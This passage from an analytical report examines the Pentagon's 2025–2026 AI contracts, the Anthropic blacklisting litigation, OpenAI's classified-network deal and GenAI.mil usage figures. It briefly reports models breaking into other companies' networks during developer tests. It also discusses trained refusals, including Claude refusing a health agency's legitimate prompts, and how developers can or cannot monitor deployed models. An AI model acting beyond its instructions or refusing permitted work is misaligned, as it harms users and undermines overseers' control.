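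The official who spoke to DefenseScoop described bigger goals, saying that OpenAI would work on "our hardest challenges" and that the Pentagon needed agentic workflows to increase "Joint Force lethality and enterprise efficiencies". "Lethality" is an odd word for a contract about personal assistants, even though Pentagon officials use it loosely and it can cover anything that helps a unit fight, including faster repairs.

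The term "workflow" is narrower than "agent" because a workflow has a start, an end and a place in somebody's routine. According to Breaking Defense, the Army had already used generative AI to turn presidential orders to send equipment to Ukraine into entries in its tracking system. An agentic version might read the order, look for each item in the warehouse records, post the entries and send any shortage to an officer for a decision. It could do this without being free to take on other work.

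But the CDAO did not name the workflows it wanted, and *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) noted that the Pentagon did not specify which missions the program would support. The best available guide is a list the CDAO drew up the year before for its rapid capabilities cell, which DefenseScoop mentioned alongside the award. Under warfighting, the list includes operational planning, decision support, weapons testing, uncrewed systems, information operations and cyber operations. Under enterprise management, it includes legal analysis, human resources, procurement and software development.

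The new contracts paid the companies for development work. The anonymous official called access to "top tier talent" critical for building the workflows, so the Pentagon was partly buying engineers' time. It had separate ways to give its staff a chatbot. In the same announcement, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office said that combatant commands and the Joint Staff could use commercial models through an Army service, and that other staff could use models built into the department's data platforms, including the Maven Smart System.

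OpenAI (2025) presented the contract as a pilot program to transform the Pentagon's "administrative operations". Its examples were health care for service members and their families, the handling of program and purchasing data, and cyber defense. The announcement does not mention warfighting. An OpenAI spokesperson described a broader scope to DefenseScoop, saying the company would explore how its tools could "improve military operations" and that the applications were "yet to be determined" but "could include all of our services". Every use would have to comply with OpenAI's policies, which prohibited the development or use of weapons.

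The buyer described the agreement in terms of lethality, while the seller said it ruled out weapons. These descriptions can both be accurate if agents help plan and supply operations without controlling weapons. But the two sides signed without a shared public account of where military operations end and the use of weapons begins.

The other companies were no more specific about the work their AI would do. When it signed, Anthropic still planned to work with the department to find where its models would help most, and then to build prototypes fine-tuned on the department's data. *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025) listed what the Pentagon "may deploy", including Google's AI chips, its Agentspace product for workplace agents and its data centers across the continental United States. Google wanted to help the department "scale the adoption of agentic AI across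 enterprise systems", which suggests large-scale office work. xAI used the occasion to promote a new unit for government business, according to *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025).

### The pages released in 2026

Outsiders had little more than these statements until September 2026, when The Intercept published *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The article drew on more than 400 pages that the outlet had obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit, with help from the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The pages include the original paperwork for all four agreements and some later amendments, but the government had heavily redacted many of the pages.

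Under the agreements, the companies are to build prototypes that "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". A prototype needs to serve only one of these aims, and almost any software a military would pay for serves at least one. According to The Intercept, the clause applies across the entire armed forces. The applications range from warfighting and automated decision-making to logistics and military intelligence.

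Another passage in all four agreements describes the hoped-for result as "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for problems in "areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". The words "such as" leave room for other fields. The passage also refers to refining the models themselves, whereas a contractor could build a military product around a model without changing it, as is common in ordinary business software. The published wording could mean fine-tuning a separate military copy, as Anthropic described, or feeding military experience into the models that everyone uses.

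The provision on information sharing makes the second possibility more plausible. It lets the Pentagon give the companies briefings on missions and threats, its plans for adopting AI, and "benchmarks datasets for DoD use cases". A benchmark is a set of test problems with a way to score the answers. If the Pentagon gave a developer several hundred questions of the kind an intelligence analyst faces, the developer could run each new model on them, see where it fails and adjust the training before release. A customer that supplies such tests can influence a general model without ordering a special one. The contracts describe a similar purpose for the briefings, which is to "inform development / release of technologies". The published passages don't establish that any developer has changed a commercial model in response to such tests or briefings.

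The companies also agreed to comment on the Pentagon's AI strategies and to brief it on how their models perform and how they expect the technology to develop. Google is also to brief the Pentagon, in classified and unclassified settings, on the "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries", and to lead seminars on responsible use. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies are to join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, in which participants discuss how they would respond to each stage of an invented crisis.

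The companies also agreed to forecast risks and to imagine threats that their own future models might create. The contracts say that frontier developers have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and can help the department "avoid strategic surprise". This reasoning is fairly sensible, because a developer knows what its next model can do months before anyone else, and a military that learns of a new hacking ability only on release day has lost time to prepare. The Pentagon was therefore buying early knowledge of general-purpose AI as well as the use of it.

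Later versions of the contracts add deliverables, but the government redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The amendments of early 2026 that extended the agreements to classified networks led to the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

Even where legible, the release is an imperfect record. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and OpenAI have since described two of the documents, which include a request for models that seldom refuse, as drafts released in error. However, The Intercept had asked only for executed contracts, and no page was marked as a draft. The objection did not concern the passages on purpose, information sharing or risk forecasting.

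### A general capability or a set of prototypes

Several facts support the view that the Pentagon bought a general capability. The purpose clause excludes almost nothing, and the Pentagon used much the same text for four different companies. A buyer with particular products in mind would normally specify them, but these contracts seem to specify a kind of supplier. OpenAI said that the applications could include all its services, and Anthropic's first task was to look for uses. Breaking Defense observed that the money was going to "widely available, widely applicable commercial tech" rather than custom military research. Later events also fit this view. The Pentagon added deliverables as it went along, and according to The Intercept, the prototypes became the basis for the AI tools that now run across the department's classified networks.

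The argument that the contracts cover only bounded prototypes starts with their legal form, since a prototype is a trial. A broad purpose clause may only let the Pentagon try several things without rewriting the contract each time, and it doesn't oblige any company to deliver one system that does them all. The $2 million also pays for a small team of engineers, not for agents throughout the armed forces. Several of the unredacted deliverables are briefings, seminars and exercises, which look more like consulting than software. The CDAO also asked for workflows, each of which could have a fixed task, a short list of approved tools and a human check at the end. The redacted pages may contain such specifications.

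The Pentagon much more likely wanted general-purpose models than narrow ones. The published text does not tie the models to any weapon, and its list of possible uses is too long and varied for narrow software. The Pentagon bought access to general models, and to the people who make them, to find uses it had not yet identified. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that militaries want AI only for better weapons.

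The wording is weak evidence that the Pentagon wanted agents to act with little supervision. No published passage sets how many steps an agent may take without approval, or allows one to move from its assigned job to another. Many of the workflows could count as services in Drexler's sense, because each would deliver a bounded result and stop. The Pentagon's request for "agentic" work is therefore weaker evidence against Drexler's view than the word suggests. A rule limiting the capability of the underlying models could affect all of these workflows, but a rule limiting only how long an agent may act alone might not affect most of them.

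### Criticism and the companies' replies

Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge who studies big data and machine learning in war, told The Intercept that the documents appeared to be the first to show how closely the developers and the Pentagon work together. She described engineers "working in lockstep" with the department on systems "for surveillance, targeting, and killing". In her view, the contracts cast doubt on the companies' announced limits. Anthropic and OpenAI still spoke of firm red lines on autonomous weapons long after signing agreements that mentioned "autonomous systems".

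Goodfriend is right that the relationship is close. Briefings on plans and threats, joint exercises and advice on strategy go well beyond what a software vendor normally provides. Her point about autonomous systems is weaker, because the Pentagon uses the term for unarmed vehicles and software as well as weapons, and the published passage mentions such systems only as one area where refined models might help. Under that wording, a company could work on navigation for a supply truck without breaking a promise about autonomous weapons. But the passage would not stop it from working on targeting either, so any limit would have to come from another clause or from the company's usage policy.

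Heidy Khlaaf, who had criticized OpenAI for deleting its military ban in 2024 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected most to the risk forecasting. She told The Intercept that the companies' forecasts so far had little evidence and focused on risks that suited the companies, such as an AI arms race or speculative threats to human existence. She called letting developers judge the dangers of their own products a conflict of interest and a "subversion of democratic processes". She also doubted that the companies were fit for the work, since OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' networks during tests.

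The developers have a conflict of interest, because they hope for production contracts and their forecasts that rivals will soon have dangerous agents encourage the Pentagon to buy some first. The break-ins are a reason to distrust the developers' control of their models, but they are also evidence that warnings about capable agents acting outside their instructions had some basis. The contracts would be easier to defend if the Pentagon treated the forecasts as one source among several and had outsiders check them. Khlaaf asked for this kind of check when the Pentagon made the awards, calling independent assessment a "core requirement of military and safety-critical systems" in the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*.

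Anthropic, Google and xAI did not comment to The Intercept on their contracts. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company's tools supported "legitimate national security work", including cyber defense. He said the signed agreement ruled out using them for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions. His reply answers part of Goodfriend's criticism, though outsiders cannot yet check it against a complete contract. The reply does not address the exchange of information or Khlaaf's objection to self-assessment.

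### What contract papers leave out

A contract of this kind sets out what the parties may do and what they owe each other, but it doesn't cover much of what matters about an agent. For example, one agent might draft a list of possible targets for an intelligence staff and wait for an analyst to open it, while another might send its list straight to the next system, where an officer has thirty seconds to object. Both would fit the purpose clause as tools that "enhance military decision making", and their invoices could be identical. Account permissions, software settings and local orders determine which way an agent works, and the military can change these without amending the contract.

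The public record also does not show which prototypes the companies delivered by the original date of July 2026, how many met the Pentagon's criteria for success or how many people use them. Even an agreement that ran its full term may have produced demonstrations that no unit adopted. Toh and Ayoub, in their Brennan Center report, found "minimal transparency" about military AI in general, including the types of system the Pentagon is adopting and how safe and effective they are. Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology told The Intercept that the public deserved to know how the department uses the technology and "under what constraints".

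The release included a contract for OpenAI's deployment on classified networks, but the government had blacked out the entire section on "System Oversight." More documents may still come out, since The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent ones from the other companies when it published its findings.

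## What court records and the 2026 agreements show about who sets the limits

Court records contain some details that the contract releases omit. In March 2026, Anthropic sued the Pentagon in two courts, and the government filed its whole administrative record for one case on the public docket, including emails, memos and sworn statements. Although the record covers only one developer, and each side selected and argued from it to win, it is the most detailed public evidence of how a frontier developer and a military bargained over what a general-purpose model may do.

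### From negotiation to blacklist

The fullest account is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on August 27 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. The terms for Claude Gov were much looser than Anthropic's public policy. By January 2026 they allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

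For a long time the Pentagon did not treat these two limits as a danger. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and then made the July 2025 agreement with the company. The dispute began that fall, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft clauses for three months.

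On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand beyond Anthropic, ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services. The order was in a memorandum on AI strategy, which included a passage headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The language lets the military use a model for any legal purpose, with no further limits from the developer. Anthropic was now asking for an exception to a rule that also applied to all its competitors.

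Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. By the undisputed account of an Anthropic executive who was there, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said no other vendor had raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security and is barred from defense systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

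Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade any company that did business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on March 3. On March 4, the day Anthropic received notice of it, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

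### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth based his determination on two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to go to a different court to challenge his use of each. Congress wrote both laws to keep compromised technology out of government systems, but defined the danger differently in each.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense authorization act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
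| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, in Washington |
| Result | Struck down, August 27, 2026 | Upheld 2–1, September 25, 2026 |

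Lin held that section 3252 targets covert acts and hacks, and that openly insisting on contract terms is neither. She also found that the evidence did not support the government's account of the technology. The only risk analysis was a four-page memo by Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that a deployed model is static and that the company cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use.

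The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future model. Lin answered that many defense software suppliers could try something similar and that the Pentagon decides when to install a new version. Anthropic differed from other suppliers because it had asked questions and criticized the department in public. Michael's memo cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for concern. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing protected speech and had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond beforehand.

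There were also procedural failures. The law requires the secretary to consider less intrusive measures, but the record contains no discussion of any. Government lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for ordering contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. Anthropic lost one substantive claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin also stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

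The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on section 4713 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk. Katsas relied on three facts: Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, these had stopped it from performing tasks for government users more than once, and the two sides had recently disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. The department was therefore unsure that Claude would work when needed.

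Anthropic had argued that the 2018 law covers only suppliers with hostile intent. The majority disagreed, reading "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, for good or bad reasons, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, had filed a brief for Anthropic.

The majority also rejected the free-speech claim. Katsas accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (Reason, 2026) reproduces his timeline. Anthropic had advocated limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had still given it a contract. Negotiations continued after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January.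 The department acted only after the company had refused the term. In Katsas's view, Hegseth's insults did not change the subject of the dispute.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute and did not reach the free-speech question. She concluded from the statute's text and history that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who carry out subversive acts by deceptive means. CCIA quotes her as saying that the majority's definition makes a contractor a certain risk, not just a possible one, if it is able and willing to enforce a restriction the department considers unreasonable.

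The difference in wording explains part of the split. "Any person" is broader than "an adversary", so a judge could have ruled against Anthropic under one law and for it under the other. But Henderson's reading fits the 2018 list better, because the words before "otherwise manipulate" describe sabotage, malice and theft. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise objects that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress had explained the threats it had in mind. Katsas's best point is that a developer's good intentions don't help soldiers if its model stops working in the middle of a rescue.

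The courts also gave different weight to the same incidents. In one, Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Lin saw a minor fault that nobody thought malicious, but the majority treated such refusals as evidence that Claude might fail to perform as asked. The dispute over the overseas operation began when an Anthropic executive reportedly questioned Claude's use in it while talking to a contractor. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The episode is weak evidence that the company planned to interfere, though it could reasonably make a commander ask what would happen next time.

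### Where the cases and the removal of Claude stand

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to the petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a law-school database entry. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

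Until the court decides, both rulings remain in effect. Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, so civilian agencies may use Claude, and an aircraft manufacturer may use it for business unrelated to the military. The section 4713 exclusion, which has never been suspended, still allows the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to pause the exclusion, describing the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained" financial risk compared with the danger of judges managing military AI supply during a war.

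On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by the start of September. It is less clear how far the removal has gone. Clearinghouse records that the department canceled its contracts with Anthropic and began taking Claude out of its systems. But the government's lawyers, arguing before Lin that the company had suffered little harm, said its federal contracts had not yet been terminated.

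Meanwhile, other parts of the government were becoming more willing to work with Anthropic. In April the company announced Mythos, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and briefed senior officials on it. Amodei held talks at the White House that Anthropic called productive. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy Mythos. She found this hard to reconcile with a sincere fear of sabotage. The reported deployment could also mean that officials had different aims, or that they wanted the model badly enough to accept the risk.

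### What the other developers agreed to

On February 27, hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on classified networks. OpenAI accepted the standard that Anthropic had refused, which allows the Pentagon to use the models for all lawful purposes. OpenAI nevertheless described three limits, on mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, which its spokesperson later repeated to The Intercept.

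On the same day, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, apparently for insisting on limits, and accepted what looked like much the same limits from OpenAI. Differences in wording partly explain this. Anthropic wanted to exclude lethal autonomous warfare whether or not the law allowed it. OpenAI's published clause bars its system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The Pentagon's weapons directive does not require a person to approve each shot, so the clause may add little to the Pentagon's existing restrictions.

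A limit tied to policy could also loosen when the policy does, and the White House ordered an update of the weapons directive in June. OpenAI says its agreement refers to the laws and policies in force at signing, so later changes would not widen what the Pentagon may do. This would be a real protection, but a court would have to read the whole contract to confirm it, and the public has seen only extracts.

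OpenAI's surveillance terms moved closer to Anthropic's position. The first published version relied mainly on existing law. After several days of criticism, the company and the Pentagon added language against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance using personal data bought from commercial brokers. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement. The added language covers only intentional surveillance, so an analyst tracking a foreign network may still collect a great deal about Americans without setting out to. But the addition shows that the Pentagon would accept some specific limit, at least from a supplier that had first accepted the general principle.

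xAI had agreed to the all-lawful-uses standard for classified work a few days before Anthropic's deadline, and it did not announce limits like OpenAI's. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". They included OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, as well as suppliers of chips and cloud computing. Anthropic was not among them. The announcement established the common standard, but a company could still have negotiated narrower terms in its own contract, as OpenAI had done.

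Like the 2025 contracts, these agreements leave the uses of the models open. They also give the military the right to choose those uses later without going back to the developer.

### Contract terms, trained refusals and staff oversight

A developer can use the contract, the model's training, or its own staff and monitoring software to limit what a military customer does with the model. These methods work quite differently, but they were often conflated in the dispute.

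A contractual limit is a promise by the customer. If a unit breached its contract by connecting a model to a system that selects and fires on targets, nothing in the software would prevent it. The developer would have to learn of the breach before it could complain, sue or end the agreement. Anthropic's two limits were contractual, and Lin found that the company had no technical means of enforcing them and no direct view of what the Pentagon did with Claude.

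Developers train limits into a model by rewarding some responses and discouraging others until the model tends to decline certain tasks. It then refuses such requests when they are made, whatever the contract allows, without anyone at the company having to watch. These limits are imprecise. A model may refuse a health official's legitimate question about anthrax and then answer a harmful request in unfamiliar wording. The D.C. Circuit described how Anthropic trains Claude on a written constitution of general principles, such as balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm. A commander cannot easily predict how such broad principles will apply to an unusual order.

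A developer needs continuing access to oversee its model. Anthropic's commercial service has software that detects harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, the equivalent software could not affect the model and only recorded risk scores, which Anthropic could not see. OpenAI presented its own agreement as allowing stronger oversight. Its models would run only in the cloud, with safety software that the company controlled and with security-cleared employees involved. In an internal memo that leaked in early March, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater".

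If OpenAI's description is accurate, the Pentagon accepted a supplier with more practical ability to interrupt its work than Anthropic ever had. This weakens the theory that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic to avoid interruptions, and better fits the view that it objected to a developer claiming the right to decide. However, the contract's oversight section is redacted, so outsiders cannot tell what OpenAI's staff may see or stop.

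Claude would have behaved the same way if Anthropic had signed on February 27, because trained refusals remain when a contract changes. The government told Lin it feared that Anthropic might quietly alter a model "regardless" of the contract, and she took this as a concession that signing would not have saved the company. A military that wants full use of a model therefore has a reason to bargain over the model's training as well as the contract.

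A disputed document among the papers The Intercept obtained suggests that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for models with "minimal refusal rates". The Pentagon and OpenAI call it a draft released in error, although it carried no draft marking. If it was a draft, it records only a proposal. If it was part of a signed contract, OpenAI had agreed to work toward reducing refusals, the one kind of limit that does not depend on the customer's good behavior.

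Even a signed version would not prove that OpenAI had removed all limits. The health officials' experience with Claude shows why an honest customer might want fewer refusals, and an intelligence analyst who studies foreign weapons programs would meet refusals constantly. A low overall refusal rate would not show which requests are still refused. The model might decline only the few most dangerous ones, or it might decline nothing an authorized user asks.

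### Who should decide

The Pentagon's case starts from democratic control, an argument OpenAI later made in its July principles. Voters elect a president who commands the armed forces, Congress passes the laws that bind them, and courts and inspectors enforce those laws. If a developer may forbid a lawful operation it disagrees with, a private firm holds part of a power that belongs to the public. Hegseth expressed this concern crudely when he accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power".

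The concern is also about reliability. Michael stated in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would need to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. No commander wants to wait for a software company's answer while a missile is in the air. Officers who are unsure whether a use is allowed may also avoid a tool they need. And because contractors build general models into many products, one developer's restrictions can affect users who have never read them. At the oral argument in May, Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. After the ruling, Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)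 quoted Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

Anthropic gave a mainly technical reply on weapons, telling the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. Amodei wrote that the limits came from knowing how these models behave and fail, not from "second-guessing" the military's expertise. A manufacturer makes the same kind of judgment when it refuses to certify an engine above a certain temperature, and that refusal is not generally considered a veto over the air force. The analogy weakens as models improve. A limit based on reliability ought to come with a test that would lift the limit if the model passed, and the limit is much less persuasive if the company would keep it regardless of the results.

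The surveillance argument applies even if the model makes no mistakes. Amodei argued that AI changes what surveillance can do in ways "existing law was not written to address". Government agencies can lawfully buy a good deal of personal data, such as records of where phones have been. For years, most people were protected because no agency had enough analysts to read through the movements of millions of citizens. A general-purpose agent could match those records with names, jobs, religious attendance and political donations, and write a profile of each person. Every step might be legal even though no legislature had ever approved the result. "Any lawful use" is a weak safeguard here, and it is weaker still if the department's own lawyers decide what is lawful and the operations are secret.

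This is the stronger of Anthropic's two arguments, but it shows a gap in the law without establishing that a company should fill it. Congress could prohibit the practice for every supplier and every model, including models the government builds itself. The developers' best answer is that until Congress does so, someone who understands the tool should be free to decline to supply it for that purpose. This claim is more modest than the word "veto" suggests. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its two limits.

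Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Hegseth in March that the designation looked like retaliation, since the department could have ended Anthropic's contract instead. She also asked how the department had determined that xAI's Grok was safe enough for classified systems, and pressed OpenAI for the terms of its deal. Her questions pointed to a weakness in the Pentagon's democratic argument, because elected representatives can hardly supervise limits on military AI if they have to write to the parties to find out what those limits are.

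Employees of Anthropic's competitors supported it. In late February, hundreds of workers at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their employers to hold to Anthropic's two limits. Employees of both companies then filed a brief supporting Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit, in their personal capacities. In the San Francisco case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would "chill" professional debate about the technology's potential for "catastrophic misuse". In April, hundreds of Google staff asked Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified military work. Google joined the classified-network agreements the following month. The Pentagon had lost a supplier after a staff revolt in 2018, but this time the protests did not stop Google or OpenAI from signing.

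### What one developer's refusal achieved

The military had uninterrupted access to general-purpose models after Anthropic's refusal. OpenAI reached an agreement within hours, xAI had already accepted the standard, and Claude remained available during the phase-out. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had other vendors to choose from. A developer in this position can decide what its own model is used for if it is willing to lose the customer, but it has little say over what the military does with AI.

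Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures that followed its refusal would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. Lin's injunction prevented much of this damage. But a competitor deciding whether to insist on its own limit will have noticed that the Pentagon went well beyond canceling a contract, and that an appeals court upheld part of what it did.

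Yet rival models are not perfect substitutes. The Pentagon allowed itself six months to remove Claude, which suggests that replacing a model built into many systems is slow. Michael was still trying to close a deal after the formal designation, and officials sought out Mythos weeks later for its capabilities. A developer with a clearly better model has some bargaining power while its lead lasts. Anthropic might have obtained more if other developers had held out for the same terms, and the wording OpenAI added in March suggests there was room to bargain.

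If every developer refused, the government might still be able to compel one to supply its model. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its limits, but he chose the designation instead, so no court had to decide whether the Act allows that. Even an industry-wide refusal might therefore not keep general-purpose agents out of particular military uses. A statute limiting those uses would bind the military as well as the developers, but Congress would have to pass it over the objections of a department that had just insisted on having no limits beyond the law.

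## What the US military does with general-purpose AI

By mid-2026 the Pentagon had agreements that let it use general-purpose models for anything lawful, but the agreements reveal little about how it uses them. Most public evidence of use comes from officials' speeches, testimony to Congress, news releases and the defense press. The known uses are in office work, cyber defense, planning and command, targeting, and drones. The military uses general-purpose models for office work on a very large scale, and has used them to support targeting in a war. Their use in cyber defense and planning is newer and harder to see, while drones still appear to depend mainly on narrow software.

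### Office work on GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil went live on December 9, 2025, with a version of Google's Gemini. Workers saw a pop-up that day, and some had not known about the project (Fortune, 2026). Posters appeared around the Pentagon, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in an email, quoted by Joint Base San Antonio, that the tool was on the desktops of all military personnel, civilians and contractors. ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). Before the break with Anthropic, officials had planned to add Claude too. All three models are approved for sensitive but unclassified material.

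Use grew quickly at first. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, said that about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began, on models that military laboratories had built. GenAI.mil passed one million users within two months of its launch, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. The total was almost 1.7 million by early July (Kelley, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, 2026), and Mazol still gave the same total in late September (Harper, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, 2026).

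Two days after Mazol spoke, Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* that the Pentagon's top AI officer had given a weekly figure higher than Mazol's total for everyone who had ever used the platform. The two officials were counting differently, or one of the figures was out of date.

The difference between daily users and people who have ever used the platform is even larger. Emil Michael said in June that 1.5 million people were "using AI every day". Mazol, his deputy, said in September that 1.7 million people had used the platform at some point and that about half a million seemed to use it nearly every day. Mazol's account is more plausible, and if it is right, Michael's daily figure was about three times too high. The share of the workforce that has used the platform is equally uncertain because estimates of the workforce's size vary. Officials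 have put the total at 3 million and at 3.5 million, while CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026) calls 1.7 million users "more than 42 percent" of the workforce, which implies about 4 million. The paper's author, Joshua Marcuse, works for Google Public Sector, which supplies Gemini to the platform.

Half a million regular users is still a lot, and most of the work officials describe them doing is clerical. In DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, Michael mentioned job descriptions and the annual reports that Congress requires. He said a report that took 200 hours of staff time could now take five. Fortune (2026) cited official figures showing that the number of required reports rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020.

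Evidence of the work's quality is mostly anecdotal. Jacob Glassman, another senior research official, told a conference in April about a short-staffed team that had used GenAI.mil to write a report to Congress and called it their best in five years. He did not identify the report. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026), he also said there would not necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for all the efficiency gains, and compared the problem to measuring what offices gained by replacing typewriters with word processors. Both gains are hard to measure, but generative AI can also invent statistics, and the Pentagon has published no error rates for the platform.

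### What a count of agents measures

In March 2026 the Pentagon added Agent Designer, a Google tool that lets staff build their own agents without writing code. The user describes a task in ordinary language, and the tool asks questions, then builds the agent. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* said these agents could carry out multi-step tasks, use various data sources and be shared between colleagues. Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) described them as able to work independently on tasks that a user sets.

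Some of the most popular agents draft after-action reports, which record the lessons of an exercise or operation, and staff estimates of what an operation would require. Others write descriptions of images or analyze financial data. A person is supposed to review each draft before submitting it, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). It is unknown how carefully people do this. By June, about 50,000 people, or one in 30 of the platform's users, had signed up for training on it.

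Officials have given three incompatible totals for these agents. In mid-April, an unnamed official told Breaking Defense that staff had built more than 103,000 in under five weeks. A few days later, Glassman said it had taken two weeks to build 100,000. On May 1, the Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* claimed that personnel had deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents". Two weeks later, Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, told Congress that the platform had deployed "over 60,000". The Department of War repeated "hundreds of thousands" in June, and Marcuse's essay repeated the 100,000 figure in August.

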